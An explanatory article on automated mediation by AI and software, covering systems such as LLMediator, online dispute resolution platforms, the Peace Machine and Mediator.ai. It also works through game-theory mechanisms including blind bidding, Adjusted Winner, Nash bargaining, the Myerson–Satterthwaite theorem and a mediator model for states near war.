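# Automated mediation and conflict de-escalation by AI systems

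## What is automated mediation, and what has been proposed?

Automated mediation is the use of software to help the parties to a dispute reach an agreement, without giving the software power to decide the matter. The parties may be two people, rival groups, states or other AI systems. Engineers and lawyers began to build this software when internet commerce led to disputes that courts were too slow or too far away to hear. More recently, researchers have used language models (AI systems trained on text, which can read and write messages) as mediators. A few proposals go as far as machines that would help prevent wars.

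In *LLMediator*, Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) demonstrate their software on a simple dispute that illustrates the basic distinctions. Jane buys a camera from John online, and it arrives broken. She wants compensation, but John replies that the postal service is clearly at fault and asks why he should pay.

A mediator helps the two sides talk and may propose terms but cannot impose them. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, sets the same limit in its model rules for investment disputes, which describe the mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". If the mediator suggests that John refund half the price, John can refuse. An arbitrator hears both sides and issues a decision that binds them. A moderator, like those on internet forums, polices the conversation. She can delete John's insults or lock the thread, but she takes no position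 on who owes what.

The outcomes differ too. If Jane stops swearing and drops her threat to sue, the conflict has de-escalated because it is less hostile and less is at stake, even though nobody has paid anything. If John agrees to send her 100 dollars and she agrees to end the dispute, they have a settlement. UNCITRAL describes a simplified procedure for making such a settlement binding and enforceable, and its force then comes from their agreement, not from the mediator. Reconciliation is the repair of a relationship after harm. It matters more to flatmates who fell out over a camera than to strangers who traded one, because the flatmates still have to live together. A success rate for human or automated mediators therefore means little without knowing which of these outcomes the researchers counted.

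### Four terms from game theory

Suppose the camera cost 200 dollars, both sides give Jane an even chance of winning in a small-claims court, and a hearing would cost each of them 40 dollars in fees and lost time. Without a settlement, Jane can expect 60 dollars (half of 200, less 40) and John can expect to lose 140. Those two figures are the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't settle. Any payment between 60 and 140 dollars leaves both better off than the hearing would. Negotiators use a similar idea, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" or BATNA, and some earlier negotiation software showed it to the parties so they could judge offers against it.

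The sums are hard because neither side knows all the inputs. Only John knows how well he wrapped the camera, and only Jane knows whether she dropped the box. Such facts are called private information, which is what a party knows about its own strength, costs or wishes and the other side does not. Each party also has a reason to misstate this information, since one who seems certain to win in court can hold out for more.

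Now let each of them know one small thing that counts against them, and let each choose whether to admit it or deny everything. If both admit, they divide the loss quickly and fairly. If only one admits, the other walks off with nearly everything. If both deny, they fight it out. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, with "cooperate" for admitting and "defect" for denying, and they usually give it these payoffs, Jane's first:

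| | John cooperates | John defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Jane cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Jane defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Jane gains by defecting whatever John does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for John. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no party can gain by changing only its own, even though Jane and John would each get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. A situation where each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, warns that separate AI systems could also end up in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, each undoing the others' work.

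### Three degrees of automation

LLMediator is a chat window where Jane and John write to each other. It uses GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Westermann and colleagues gave the model three tasks, each with less human control than the one before.

The most limited form of automated mediation is rewriting a party's own message. In the system described by Westermann and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrites a message when a program finds a word from a list of insults or when the writer asks for help. The prompt tells GPT-4 to keep the content but make it "less confrontational and more encouraging for an amicable settlement". The writer can then send the rewrite, edit it or send the original. Westermann and colleagues considered sending the rewrite straight to the other side but decided against it, because an inaccurate version could cause a new misunderstanding and the sender might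 resent losing control over their words.

Their own examples suggest they were right to be careful. In one, an angry neighbour writes, in effect, "I told you on 3 April that your tree was hanging over my lawn." In GPT-4's version, the neighbour "noticed" the tree on 3 April, and the warning becomes a vague phrase about having addressed the issue. Who knew what, and when, may well decide such a dispute, and the polite version makes this unclear.

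At the next degree, the model drafts messages for a human mediator. She presses a button, GPT-4 receives the ten latest messages, and she gets a draft to send or change. She can also add instructions, such as to ask about insurance, for which GPT-4 drafted a question to John about which trading platform he had used and whether it protected buyers or sellers. GPT-4 has a standing instruction to remain neutral, but when the mediator asked only for details of the camera's model, value and condition, its draft to John also included a statement that part of the responsibility lay in the packaging. Westermann and colleagues note that this is an opinion a mediator may not want to give. They also worry that a draft could anchor a mediator who would otherwise have found a better approach, and they leave open whether checking drafts is faster than writing messages from scratch.

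At the third degree, the model intervenes alone and sends its messages directly to both parties. Jane and John would then have received the remark about packaging as the mediator's view, with no human mediator to remove it first. Software could step in after a long silence, when the parties get angry, every ten messages or so, or when a party asks. The prototype steps in only when asked. Westermann and colleagues regard this mode as purely experimental, and see a use for it mainly where a dispute is too small to justify the cost of a human mediator or where a region has too few mediators.

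The evidence at this stage came from a handful of invented disputes, not settlements between real parties, and the researchers judged the transcripts themselves. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) later reported a blind comparison of language models and human annotators on 50 dispute scenarios.

### Online dispute resolution

LLMediator belongs to an older field called online dispute resolution (ODR), which covers negotiation, mediation and arbitration conducted mainly over the internet. One of the early large services was SquareTrade, which eBay contracted to handle disputes between its buyers and sellers. The person with the complaint filled in a form, selecting the type of problem and the remedies they would accept from a list. The other party received an email and did the same. If both had selected the same remedy, the dispute was settled. If not, the site moved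 them to a negotiation page with deadlines and little room for free text, and for a small fee they could call in a human mediator. Both had a reason to take part, since the buyer wanted redress and the seller wanted a good rating.

Other services used blind bidding for disputes where only the amount was at issue. Each side enters figures that the other cannot see, and the software announces a settlement only if it finds one that both have accepted. In a 2001 book, Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called such technology the "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the neutral human third party.

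UNCITRAL's *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016) gave the field a common outline. The Notes are non-binding and cover low-value, cross-border sales and service contracts. In slides on the Notes, Dennis describes a sequence that starts with an intake step to diagnose the problem, followed by negotiation between the parties, mediation, and possibly arbitration. On a platform built this way, a human neutral gets involved only after the parties have failed to resolve the dispute themselves, which accounts for much of the saving.

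On PARLe-OPC, a platform that the Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal developed and runs with Quebec's consumer protection authority, 70% of cases settle, 45% in negotiation and 25% in mediation. Westermann and colleagues, who work at or with the same laboratory, report these figures without a comparison group, so they do not show how many disputes would have settled without the platform. Software had also begun to monitor such exchanges before language models. Karl Branting and colleagues trained one system on messages from an online court. It alerted a human facilitator when a negotiation turned hostile or went quiet, and suggested stock replies.

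International rule-making is moving slowly. In July 2025 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) asked its secretariat to continue exploratory work on dispute resolution through platforms. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026) went before the commission's summer 2026 session.

### The Peace Machine

Timo Honkela, a Finnish professor who had worked on machine learning and language for three decades, was diagnosed with incurable brain cancer in 2014. He devoted his remaining years to a proposal that he published in 2017 as *Rauhankone* ("Peace Machine"). *Co-Operation as an Asymmetric Form of Human-Computer Creativity* (Hämäläinen and Honkela, 2019) describes it as a collection of applications, rather than one machine, in three areas: better communication, the understanding of emotions, and better conditions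 in society.

The most distinctive part is a program that would gradually learn what each person in an argument means by the words they use, based on what they write and say. It would then point out where their meanings differ. In the University of Helsinki's *A learning machine as a messenger of peace*, Honkela gives the example of two people who argue over whether a deal is fair. They may agree about the deal and disagree only about what "fair" means. He called the process of resolving such differences "meaning negotiations". CMI's *Dialogue of a million people*, an account of a speech he gave in Helsinki, reports his finding that Democrats and Republicans in the United States understand the concept of health in significantly different ways.

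Other parts would model the emotions of the people involved and search for "win-win" outcomes by multi-objective optimisation, which looks for options that serve several parties' aims at once. During a conversation, the software might also steer people away from a dangerous topic or warn them against a hurtful phrase. Hämäläinen and Honkela even allow it to recommend some vagueness when an ambiguous sentence would leave both sides room for a helpful reading. They place its possible roles, including mediator and something closer to a leader, on a scale from passive to active.

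Views differ somewhat on what the machine is for. On Ahlback Agency's page for *Peace Machine*, the Finnish politician Pekka Haavisto imagines it advising the UN Security Council, and also as a phone app for everyday conflicts. Hämäläinen and Honkela focus on "any two or more people" rather than talks between nations. They hypothesize that matching people's concepts would greatly improve communication, but say this still needs testing. Matching concepts would probably do little for Jane and John, who understand each other well and both want the same money. Only the search for win-win terms could help them. Honkela accepted that the machine would reduce its users' privacy, and he expected the project to take "one hundred years or so".

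He also hoped for national conversations in which technology would gather the views of a million people. The Habermas Machine, a later system that drafts statements for divided groups, does something similar on a smaller scale. In *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, Hirblinger (2022) argues against leaving the mediation of armed conflicts to a machine. Peace processes now generate more social media posts, survey answers and messages than a mediation team can read, so the team needs software to analyse them. But the software works poorly when the context shifts, and its findings are of little use unless the mediators and the warring parties accept them. He therefore proposes that researchers study human-machine hybrids rather than autonomous peacemakers.

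### Medi, a mediator trained on a game

In discussing the use of AI in war, Critch and Russell ask whether AI could also weaken states' incentives to fight, for instance by brokering treaties that both sides can accept. They think any single attempt is unlikely to succeed, but that the possible gain is large enough to justify trying. As a first step, they suggest a modest experiment as a topic for doctoral research.

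Alice can see the goal of a video game but has no controller. Bob, on the other side of the world, has the controller but cannot see the goal. Alice may write to Bob at a cost, which stands for the effort of writing an email, or she may pick a message at no cost from a list that an AI assistant called Medi has prepared. All three share one score:

*R* = Bob's score in the game − the cost of the messages that Alice wrote herself

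This is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which several agents each see part of a changing situation, choose their own actions and earn a joint reward. At first, Alice's own messages will be much better than Medi's. The research question is whether practice across many players and games can make Medi's free suggestions worth choosing.

The players in this game have no conflict, so on its own it trains an interpreter. Mediation begins with the second version, in which Alice and Bob each have a goal and can take actions that affect both goals, and Medi suggests messages to both. Medi can also send them both the same message at once, which becomes a "contract" between them if both accept. Critch and Russell do not give a scoring rule for this version, and it is not obvious how to choose one when the players want different things.

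One difficulty Critch and Russell identify is that a deal, like a bet, can look good to both sides and still be bad for one of them. Suppose that John offers Jane his insurance claim for the camera in place of a refund. Jane thinks the insurer will almost certainly pay the full 200 dollars, while John thinks the chance is one in ten. The claim is therefore worth nearly 200 dollars to her and 20 to him. Both sign happily, and if John is right, Jane has given up her refund for very little. A mediator with accurate odds could refuse to propose such a deal, but the party who finds the fairer offer unattractive may then leave the negotiation. Critch and Russell conclude that this trade-off disappears only when the parties come to share the same beliefs.

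### The case for automation

Proponents first argue that going to court is expensive, slow and stressful, often too much so to be worthwhile in a dispute over something like a camera. Westermann and colleagues cite a UN task force's estimate that at any given time 1.5 billion people have a legal problem they cannot resolve, and another estimate that unresolved problems cost Canada 746 million dollars in 2014.

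Human mediators are also scarce. A mediator who only checks drafts might handle more disputes than one who writes every message, and a system that works alone could mediate every dispute, however small, at any hour. The UN Information Service adds that the parties need not meet in person, which matters when the buyer and seller live in different countries.

Confidentiality is another advantage, especially in blind bidding. Jane can tell the program the lowest sum she would accept, and John learns it only if they reach a deal. If the bidding fails, she has revealed nothing to John and can still go to court.

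Blind bidding follows a rule that the operator can publish in advance, so both sides can read how the software turns their bids into a settlement, and either can check the result afterwards. They have no comparable way to check a human mediator's hunch about where they might agree.

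## How can a computer work out terms that both sides accept?

### Blind bidding

Blind bidding needs only one number from each party. Suppose John accepts that he owes Jane something for the broken camera, and they disagree only about the amount. Jane secretly enters the lowest payment she would accept, and John secretly enters the highest he would make. If her figure is no higher than his, the program picks a payment between the two, often by splitting the difference. With the disagreement points from the earlier example, if both are honest, Jane enters 60 dollars, John enters 140, and he pays her 100.

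Neither side has much reason to bid honestly, though. If Jane expects John to enter 140, she can ask for 120 and collect the midpoint, 130. Each extra dollar she asks for raises the payment by 50 cents, as long as her figure stays below his. John gains in the same way by entering less than he would really pay. Keeping the bids secret doesn't remove this incentive, because the program still uses them to set the price. Some services instead choose a figure that favours whoever came into range first, which gives both sides a reason to concede early.

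If both exaggerate, they can miss a deal that would have suited them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, describe an equilibrium that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had worked out for this game between a buyer and a seller. To apply it to the camera, treat Jane as selling her claim and John as buying it. Each knows only their own limit, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 dollars. They then bid as follows:

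Jane's bid = ⅔ × her true limit + 50

John's bid = ⅔ × his true limit + 16.67

If Jane would take 60 and John would pay 140, she enters 90, he enters 110, and they still settle at 100. But if she would take 80 and he would pay 120, she enters about 103 and he enters about 97. The program finds no overlap, although any payment between 80 and 120 would have benefited both. In this equilibrium they settle only when John's true limit is at least 50 dollars above Jane's, so they miss about 44% of the deals worth making. The missed deals are the least valuable, so they account for only about 16% of the possible gain.

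### Adjusted Winner

Many disputes are about several things at once, which makes them easier to settle if the parties have different priorities. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a procedure called Adjusted Winner to make use of this. Suppose two business partners, Anna and Ben, are splitting up and have to divide a vineyard and a large stock of wine. The program asks each of them to spread 100 points over the two assets.

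| | Vineyard | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 70 | 30 |
| **Ben** | 40 | 60 |

The program first gives each item to whoever put more points on it. Anna gets the vineyard, worth 70 points to her, and Ben gets the wine, worth 60 to him. Anna is ahead, so the program moves some of her property to Ben until they have equal points, each by their own count. If she had won several items, it would start with the one where the ratio of her points to Ben's was lowest, because there she loses the fewest points for each point he gains. She has only the vineyard, so the program gives Ben one eleventh of it. She loses 6.4 points and he gains 3.6, which leaves both with 63.6.

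Neither party would want to swap shares with the other in this division. In *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that always gives both parties equal points, leaves no change that would help one without hurting the other, and splits at most one item. They also list uses that scholars have suggested, including divorces, border conflicts and water disputes. In one earlier analysis, the agreement between Israel and Egypt during Jimmy Carter's presidency was very close to what Adjusted Winner would have produced, though the analysts had to assign the points themselves. New York University patented the procedure and licensed it to a law firm, Fair Outcomes.

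All of this assumes that Anna and Ben report their points honestly. Suppose Anna guesses that Ben will report 40 for the vineyard and 60 for the wine. She needs only 41 points to win the vineyard, so she reports 41 for it and 59 for the wine. The program now counts her as behind, 41 to 60, and gives her some of Ben's wine to make up the difference. Measured by their true wishes, she gets 75 points and he gets 50. Ben could do the same to her by reporting 69 for the vineyard and 31 for the wine. If they both try it, the program gives Ben most of the vineyard and Anna all of the wine, which is nearly the opposite of what they wanted. The table shows their true points, rounded, with Anna's first.

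| | Ben is honest | Ben misreports |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna is honest** | 64, 64 | 50, 71 |
| **Anna misreports** | 75, 50 | 36, 36 |

This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, because someone who expects the other to misreport does better by staying honest. Aziz and colleagues show that an honest party receives at least half of their own total points, whatever the other reports. They also show that when both sides know each other's wishes and act strategically, there may be no exact equilibrium under the usual way of breaking ties. If one party may settle ties in their own favour, an exact equilibrium always exists, and the parties' combined points are at least three quarters of what honesty would have given them.

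The split can still be lopsided. In one such equilibrium, Anna reports her true points, Ben copies them and breaks the ties, and she gets 50 while he gets 71. Each side therefore benefits from knowing what the other wants and from making its own preferences hard to guess.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The Adjusted Winner calculation leaves out what happens if the talks fail. If Anna could get 65 points without Ben's agreement, she would turn down her 63.6, and a mediator could not make her accept it. The mathematician John Nash published a rule in 1950 that includes the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that gives the highest value for this product:

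(Anna's points − her points without a deal) × (Ben's points − his points without a deal)

A division that leaves either of them with no gain scores zero, however well the other does.

Suppose first that both get nothing if the talks fail. Giving Anna the whole vineyard and Ben all the wine scores 70 × 60 = 4,200. The Adjusted Winner division scores less, about 4,050. Moving wine to Anna also lowers the score. For example, moving a tenth of it gives 73 × 54 = 3,942. The solution is therefore 70 points for Anna and 60 for Ben, with nothing split.

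Now suppose that Anna can afford a much better lawyer. If they went to court, she would come away with property worth 60 points to her, while Ben's legal fees would use up whatever he won. The old division now scores only (70 − 60) × 60 = 600. If Ben gives her a share *w* of the wine, she has 70 + 30*w* points and he has 60 − 60*w*, so the score is

(10 + 30*w*) × (60 − 60*w*)

The score is highest when *w* is one third. Anna then gets 80 points and Ben gets 40, for a score of 20 × 40 = 800.

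Anna and Ben want the same things as before, and the vineyard and the wine have not changed. Ben has lost a third of his points only because Anna can better withstand a fight. Yet the rule is fair in a formal sense. Nash proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions: it leaves no joint gain unused, it treats parties in identical positions identically, its answer doesn't depend on the scale on which either party counts points, and its answer stays the same if someone removes an option it didn't select. None of these conditions requires the disagreement point to be fair, so the result reflects the parties' existing bargaining power. A weaker party who takes the computed answer for a neutral judgment may not notice this.

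Anna's freedom to refuse explains only part of her advantage. She would accept any share worth more than 60 points rather than go to court, including the 63.6 she would get under Adjusted Winner. She gets 80 because the program's designers chose Nash's rule to select one division from the many she would accept.

The rule also gives people a reason to bluff. Anna gains nothing by multiplying all her points by ten, because that doesn't change which division scores highest. But if she falsely claims that she would get 60 in court, and Ben believes her and the program uses that figure, she still gets 80. If she claims 70 and Ben claims 65, no division gives both of them what they say they could get without a deal, so the program has nothing to propose.

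### Mediator.ai

Anna and Ben had only two items to divide, but a real agreement between business partners might cover salaries, debts, working hours and who may buy out whom. To apply Nash's rule, a program needs a utility function for each party, which assigns a number to every possible set of terms, and few people could write down their own.

Mediator.ai, a service launched in 2026, uses a language model to estimate these functions. Its developer, who posts as sanity, announced it in *Show HN* on the technology forum Hacker News. The developer had the idea eight years earlier, when the developer and a fiancée hired a mediator for a prenuptial agreement and found no systematic way to get from the meetings to a final text. The developer says language models are poor at giving a utility number directly but good at judging which of two drafts suits a person better.

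A language model first interviews each party about what they want. The system then compares draft agreements in pairs and uses the comparisons to estimate how much each draft is worth to each party. These estimates can be calculated like chess ratings, in which a player who beats highly rated opponents gets a high rating. Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for the best text. It starts with a set of candidates, drops the ones that score badly, combines and alters the rest, and repeats.

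An earlier paper, *A Mediation Mechanism for Automated Negotiating Agents Whose Utility Changes over Time* (2013), proposed an automated mediator that searches for terms with a genetic algorithm when the issues depend on one another. In a business, for example, a salary may matter much more to a partner with a small share of the profits than to one with a large share. Adjusted Winner can't handle such cases because it adds up the points for separate items.

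This account of how well Mediator.ai works comes from its developer, whose announcement reports no test of whether the estimated utilities match what people would choose for themselves, or of how often the parties sign. Nash's rule needs these estimates because it depends on how strongly each party prefers one draft to another, as well as on how they rank them. Two people can rank drafts in the same order while one finds the second-best almost as good as the best and the other finds it barely acceptable, and the rule can give different answers for them. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes an algorithm that works without utility estimates. The mediator learns only which direction each party would most like to move from the current proposal, and adjusts the terms step by step. Under certain mathematical assumptions, this leads to a point where no small change would help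 both parties.

The example on the Mediator.ai website drew objections in the discussion under sanity's post. In the example, Maya and Daniel started a bakery as equal partners, but Maya now wants 70% and Daniel wants to keep his half. The proposed agreement gives Maya 60% and Daniel 40%, and lets him return to half if he fully commits again. One commenter complained that this just splits the difference between a promise and a demand to break it.

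Another commenter pointed out that someone who hardly cares about an issue, but can veto the agreement, may win large concessions from someone who cares deeply, which most people would not call fair. One reply was that Nash's rule only reflects power that exists anyway. By the everyday idea of fairness, a robber may not take your things just because he is armed, but the replier argued that this idea works only when a stronger third party, such as the state, enforces it. Since a mediator has no such force, the reply is a good reason to include the disagreement point in the calculation, but a weaker reason to call the result fair.

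### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Each of these methods gives people some reason to misstate what they want, and a cleverer program might seem to be the remedy. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, for a simple sale between two people, no program can fully solve the problem. Applied to Jane and John, their theorem concerns four requirements:

- Each of them does best by telling the truth, provided the other does too.
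- Each of them, knowing their own limit, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
- Nobody outside the dispute has to put in money.
- They make a deal whenever John would pay more than Jane would accept, and never otherwise.

Suppose each side's limit is private, gives no clue to the other side's limit, and could be any figure within some range. If the two ranges overlap, no procedure can meet all four requirements.

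The theorem also applies to procedures with more than one round of bidding. Suppose that a procedure with many rounds of offers and a skilful mediator did find every worthwhile deal. Someone could then write a program that asks Jane and John for their true limits and plays out the whole procedure for them, using the strategies they would have used themselves. Neither would have a reason to lie to the program, because it would already do any worthwhile bluffing for them. The program would therefore be an honest procedure that meets all four requirements, which the theorem rules out. Economists call the step from any procedure to an equivalent honest one the revelation principle, and it applies equally when the mediator is a language model.

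The obstacle is the cost of honesty. Jane can gain by overstating her limit, so a procedure that relies on her true figure must leave her at least as well off as the lie would. The same goes for John, and together they need more than the deal is worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the smallest subsidy that would make up the shortfall:

subsidy = ∫ *F*(*t*) × (1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the chance that Jane would accept *t* dollars, 1 − *G*(*t*) is the chance that John would pay at least *t*, and the integral runs from John's lowest possible limit to Jane's highest. With both limits anywhere between 0 and 200 dollars, the subsidy is about 33 dollars per dispute, as much as Jane and John would gain on average if they made every worthwhile deal. Without a subsidy, no procedure in this example has a higher average gain than the split-the-difference bidding described above, even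 though that bidding misses 44% of the worthwhile deals.

The developer of Mediator.ai accepts that users could overstate how well they would do without a deal, but argues that this risks losing a good agreement. Jane and John's equilibrium bids already account for that risk, and they still exaggerate. States that hide their true military strength face a similar problem.

Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier procedure, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that secures honest reports and efficient outcomes without outside money. However, some people will expect to lose by taking part once they know their own position. An arbitrator can hold them to the procedure if they agreed to it in advance, but a mediator can't, because people are free to leave mediation.

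The theorem also depends on assumptions that may not hold in a dispute. If everyone knows that Jane would take less than 90 dollars and John would pay more than 110, a program can propose 100 without asking them anything. The theorem assumes that one person's limit gives no clue to the other's. This is more plausible in a sale than in a lawsuit, where both limits depend partly on what the same judge is likely to decide. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result requires people to value each extra dollar equally, however rich they are and whatever risks they face. If the parties dislike risk strongly enough, efficient trade becomes possible, and many people in a dispute want to avoid the risk of a trial.

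Adding a second item can also help, depending on who owns what. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties who bargain over two different assets and can also pay each other money. An efficient procedure can exist if two neighbours each own half of a plot that is worth far more whole, because each may offer more for the other half than its owner would need to be paid to sell it. If one neighbour owns both halves, an efficient procedure is again impossible.

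The pattern reverses for assets that are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Efficient trade is then impossible if each party owns one, but can be possible if one party owns both, for instance when the owner would be better off with only one of two patents that cost money to maintain.

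## How can a mediator with no power make peace more likely?

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no mediator can secure every worthwhile deal, but a mediator might still secure more of them than the two sides would alone. It is not obvious how a mediator could do this if it has no money to offer, cannot enforce anything, and knows only what the parties tell it in private, because they could tell each other the same things directly.

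Roger Myerson, who proved the theorem with Mark Satterthwaite, described in a 1991 book how a mediator can use a party's secret to choose a proposal without revealing it, which the parties cannot do for themselves. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani built this idea into a model of two states on the brink of war and calculated how often the best possible mediator would keep the peace. They chose states because no court can force a settlement on them, but lawsuits and strikes, like war, also waste part of what the parties are fighting over.

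### Two states that may go to war

Two states claim the same oil field. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it, but a war would reduce its total value from 1 to θ. Each state is either strong or weak. It knows its own strength but not the other's, and believes that the other is strong with probability *q*.

Take θ = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5. When a strong state fights a weak one, it wins everything that is left, so it gets 0.7 and the weak state gets nothing. (The general model also lets the weak side win some of the time.) When two equally matched states fight, each can expect half of what is left, which is 0.35. A strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore expects this from war:

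0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525

That is more than 0.5, so a strong state rejects an equal split. A weak state expects only 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 from war, so it would accept half.

If the states knew each other's strength, they would never need to fight. Two equals could take half each, and a strong state could take 0.7 from a weak one, as much as it could win in a war. Private information is the only obstacle to peace, and the states can't remove it just by telling each other how strong they are, because a weak state may gain by claiming to be strong.

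Without any communication, a proposal to split equally leads to peace in only 25% of cases, because both states accept it only when both are weak. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2011), in the working-paper version of *Mediation and Peace*, show that an unequal proposal can raise the chance of peace to 50%, still without communication. If one state is to get 0.7 and the other 0.3, the favoured state always accepts and the other accepts if it is weak.

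### The best mediator's rule

The mediator meets each state alone and asks whether it is strong or weak. After hearing both reports, the mediator either announces a proposal or walks away. War follows if the mediator walks away or if either state rejects the proposal. In this example, the best mediator follows these rules:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
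| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong state and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 0.625; otherwise proposes an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split with probability 0.5; otherwise walks away |

If both states report honestly and accept every proposal, war breaks out only when both are strong and the mediator walks away. Both are strong in a quarter of cases, and the mediator walks away from half of those, so the chance of war is 12.5% and the chance of peace is 87.5%.

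The states do have reason to be honest and to accept, though only just. Consider a strong state that receives an equal split. Its opponent may be strong too, and the chance of that combined with an equal split is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Or its opponent may be weak, for which the chance is 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875. Given the proposal, then, the opponent is weak with probability 0.1875 ÷ 0.4375, or 3/7. War would bring the strong state

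3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5

which is exactly what the proposal offers. It would fight if it knew that the opponent was weak, and it accepts because it doesn't know.

A weak state has to decide whether to admit that it is weak. The first half of each line below covers a weak opponent, and the second half covers a strong one.

Honest: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.625 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 0.5) = 0.4375

Claims to be strong: 0.5 × (0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.4375

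A weak state that lies gets a larger share if its opponent is weak, but if its opponent is strong, lying leads half the time to a war the weak state is bound to lose. The two effects cancel out, so the weak state has no reason to lie.

A strong state that reports honestly gets 0.525 on average, the same as it would get from war. Mediation raises a weak state's average from 0.175 to 0.4375. All the benefit goes to weak states because a strong state must receive at least what it could take by force. As with the Nash bargaining solution, the terms depend on the parties' power and not on who has the better claim to the oil.

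### Why the mediator conceals what the states report

Suppose the mediator always proposed 0.7 for a strong state and 0.3 for a weak opponent. Each state could then infer the other's report from the proposal. An honest weak state would get 0.5 from a weak opponent and 0.3 from a strong one, or 0.4 on average. If it claimed to be strong, it would get 0.7 from every weak opponent, which would contribute 0.35 to its average. To keep weak states honest, the mediator could propose an equal split to only 20% of strong pairs and would have to walk away from the other 80%. Peace would then follow in 80% of all cases.

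Concealment lets the mediator walk away less often. Let *m* be the chance that the mediator proposes an equal split to a strong and a weak state, and *h* the chance that the mediator proposes one to two strong states. The two conditions are:

Weak states stay honest if 0.25*h* ≤ 0.05 + 0.2*m*

Strong states accept an equal split if 0.2*m* ≤ 0.15*h*

Raising *m* makes honesty more attractive to a weak state, which sometimes gets 0.5 against a strong opponent instead of 0.3. It also makes lying less attractive, since a false claim of strength sometimes brings only 0.5 instead of 0.7. The mediator can therefore raise *h* and still get honest reports. The second condition limits *m*, because if *m* is too high, a strong state offered an equal split will suspect that its opponent is weak and will fight. Both conditions hold with equality at *m* = 0.375 and *h* = 0.5, the values in the mediator's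 rule.

This works only if the mediator hears each report in private and keeps it secret. Hörner and colleagues compare it to shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator travels between the sides and meets each alone, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the early 1970s. If the states instead announced their strength to each other at a conference, each would know how strong the other was. Hörner and colleagues show that in this example, a single exchange of announcements can bring peace in at most 80% of cases, and that reaching 80% requires a shared lottery that sometimes breaks off the talks.

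An arbitrator who could enforce a settlement would do no better than the mediator. The best arbitrator in this example would award 0.625 to a strong state facing a weak one. A mediator can't propose 0.625, because the strong state would see that its opponent was weak and would fight for 0.7. But the mediator's mixture of proposals gives the strong state the same amount on average, since 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625. The arbitrator treats all other pairs as the mediator does, so the chance of peace is again 87.5%. The comparison assumes that a state knows its own strength before it agrees to arbitration and can still decline. An arbitrator who could force states to take part could order an equal split every time.

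Hiding the opponent's strength from a strong state helps only when *q* is within a limited range. If war leaves 0.7, that range is 0.4 to about 0.57. If strong states are more common than that, a strong state is cautious enough to accept an equal split without a mediator. If they are rarer, a strong state is too confident to accept an equal split, and the best mediator's proposals always reveal the opponent's strength.

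When war would destroy more than a third of the oil field, a strong state may also gain by pretending to be weak. It can take the smaller share if its opponent is strong, and attack if an equal split shows that its opponent is weak. The mediator counters this by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak states, so a state claiming to be weak can't always tell whether its opponent is strong or weak.

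### Why the mediator must sometimes walk away

Suppose both states have admitted to being strong. A war would give each 0.35, so both would accept 0.5. Any mediator who wanted peace would be tempted to propose an equal split, even if the rule required walking away.

If the mediator always proposed an equal split to two strong states and otherwise kept to the rule, a weak state would get 0.5625 on average by claiming to be strong, compared with 0.4375 by telling the truth. Weak states would foresee this and all claim to be strong, and the mediator would learn nothing from the reports. So the mediator has to let some avoidable wars happen to prevent a larger number of others.

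In a footnote to *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) objects that a real mediator who wants to prevent wars would not deliberately allow one after learning enough to stop it. He writes that the mediator in such theories "is really an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs".

Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who can't commit to walking away may do no better than direct talks, but they argue that real mediators and disputants recognise the value of this commitment. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, add that a professional mediator has a long-term reputation to protect. A mediator who doesn't follow through will hear more lies in later disputes. This argument applies better to a mediator who handles hundreds of commercial disputes than to an envoy trying to stop one war.

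Kydd meant "automaton" as a criticism, but the word fairly describes a computer program. A program that follows a published rule has no desire for peace that could tempt it to break the rule. If the parties know that its operator can't override it, they have good reason to believe it will end the mediation when the rule requires it. Software could therefore provide a commitment that human mediators find hard to make.

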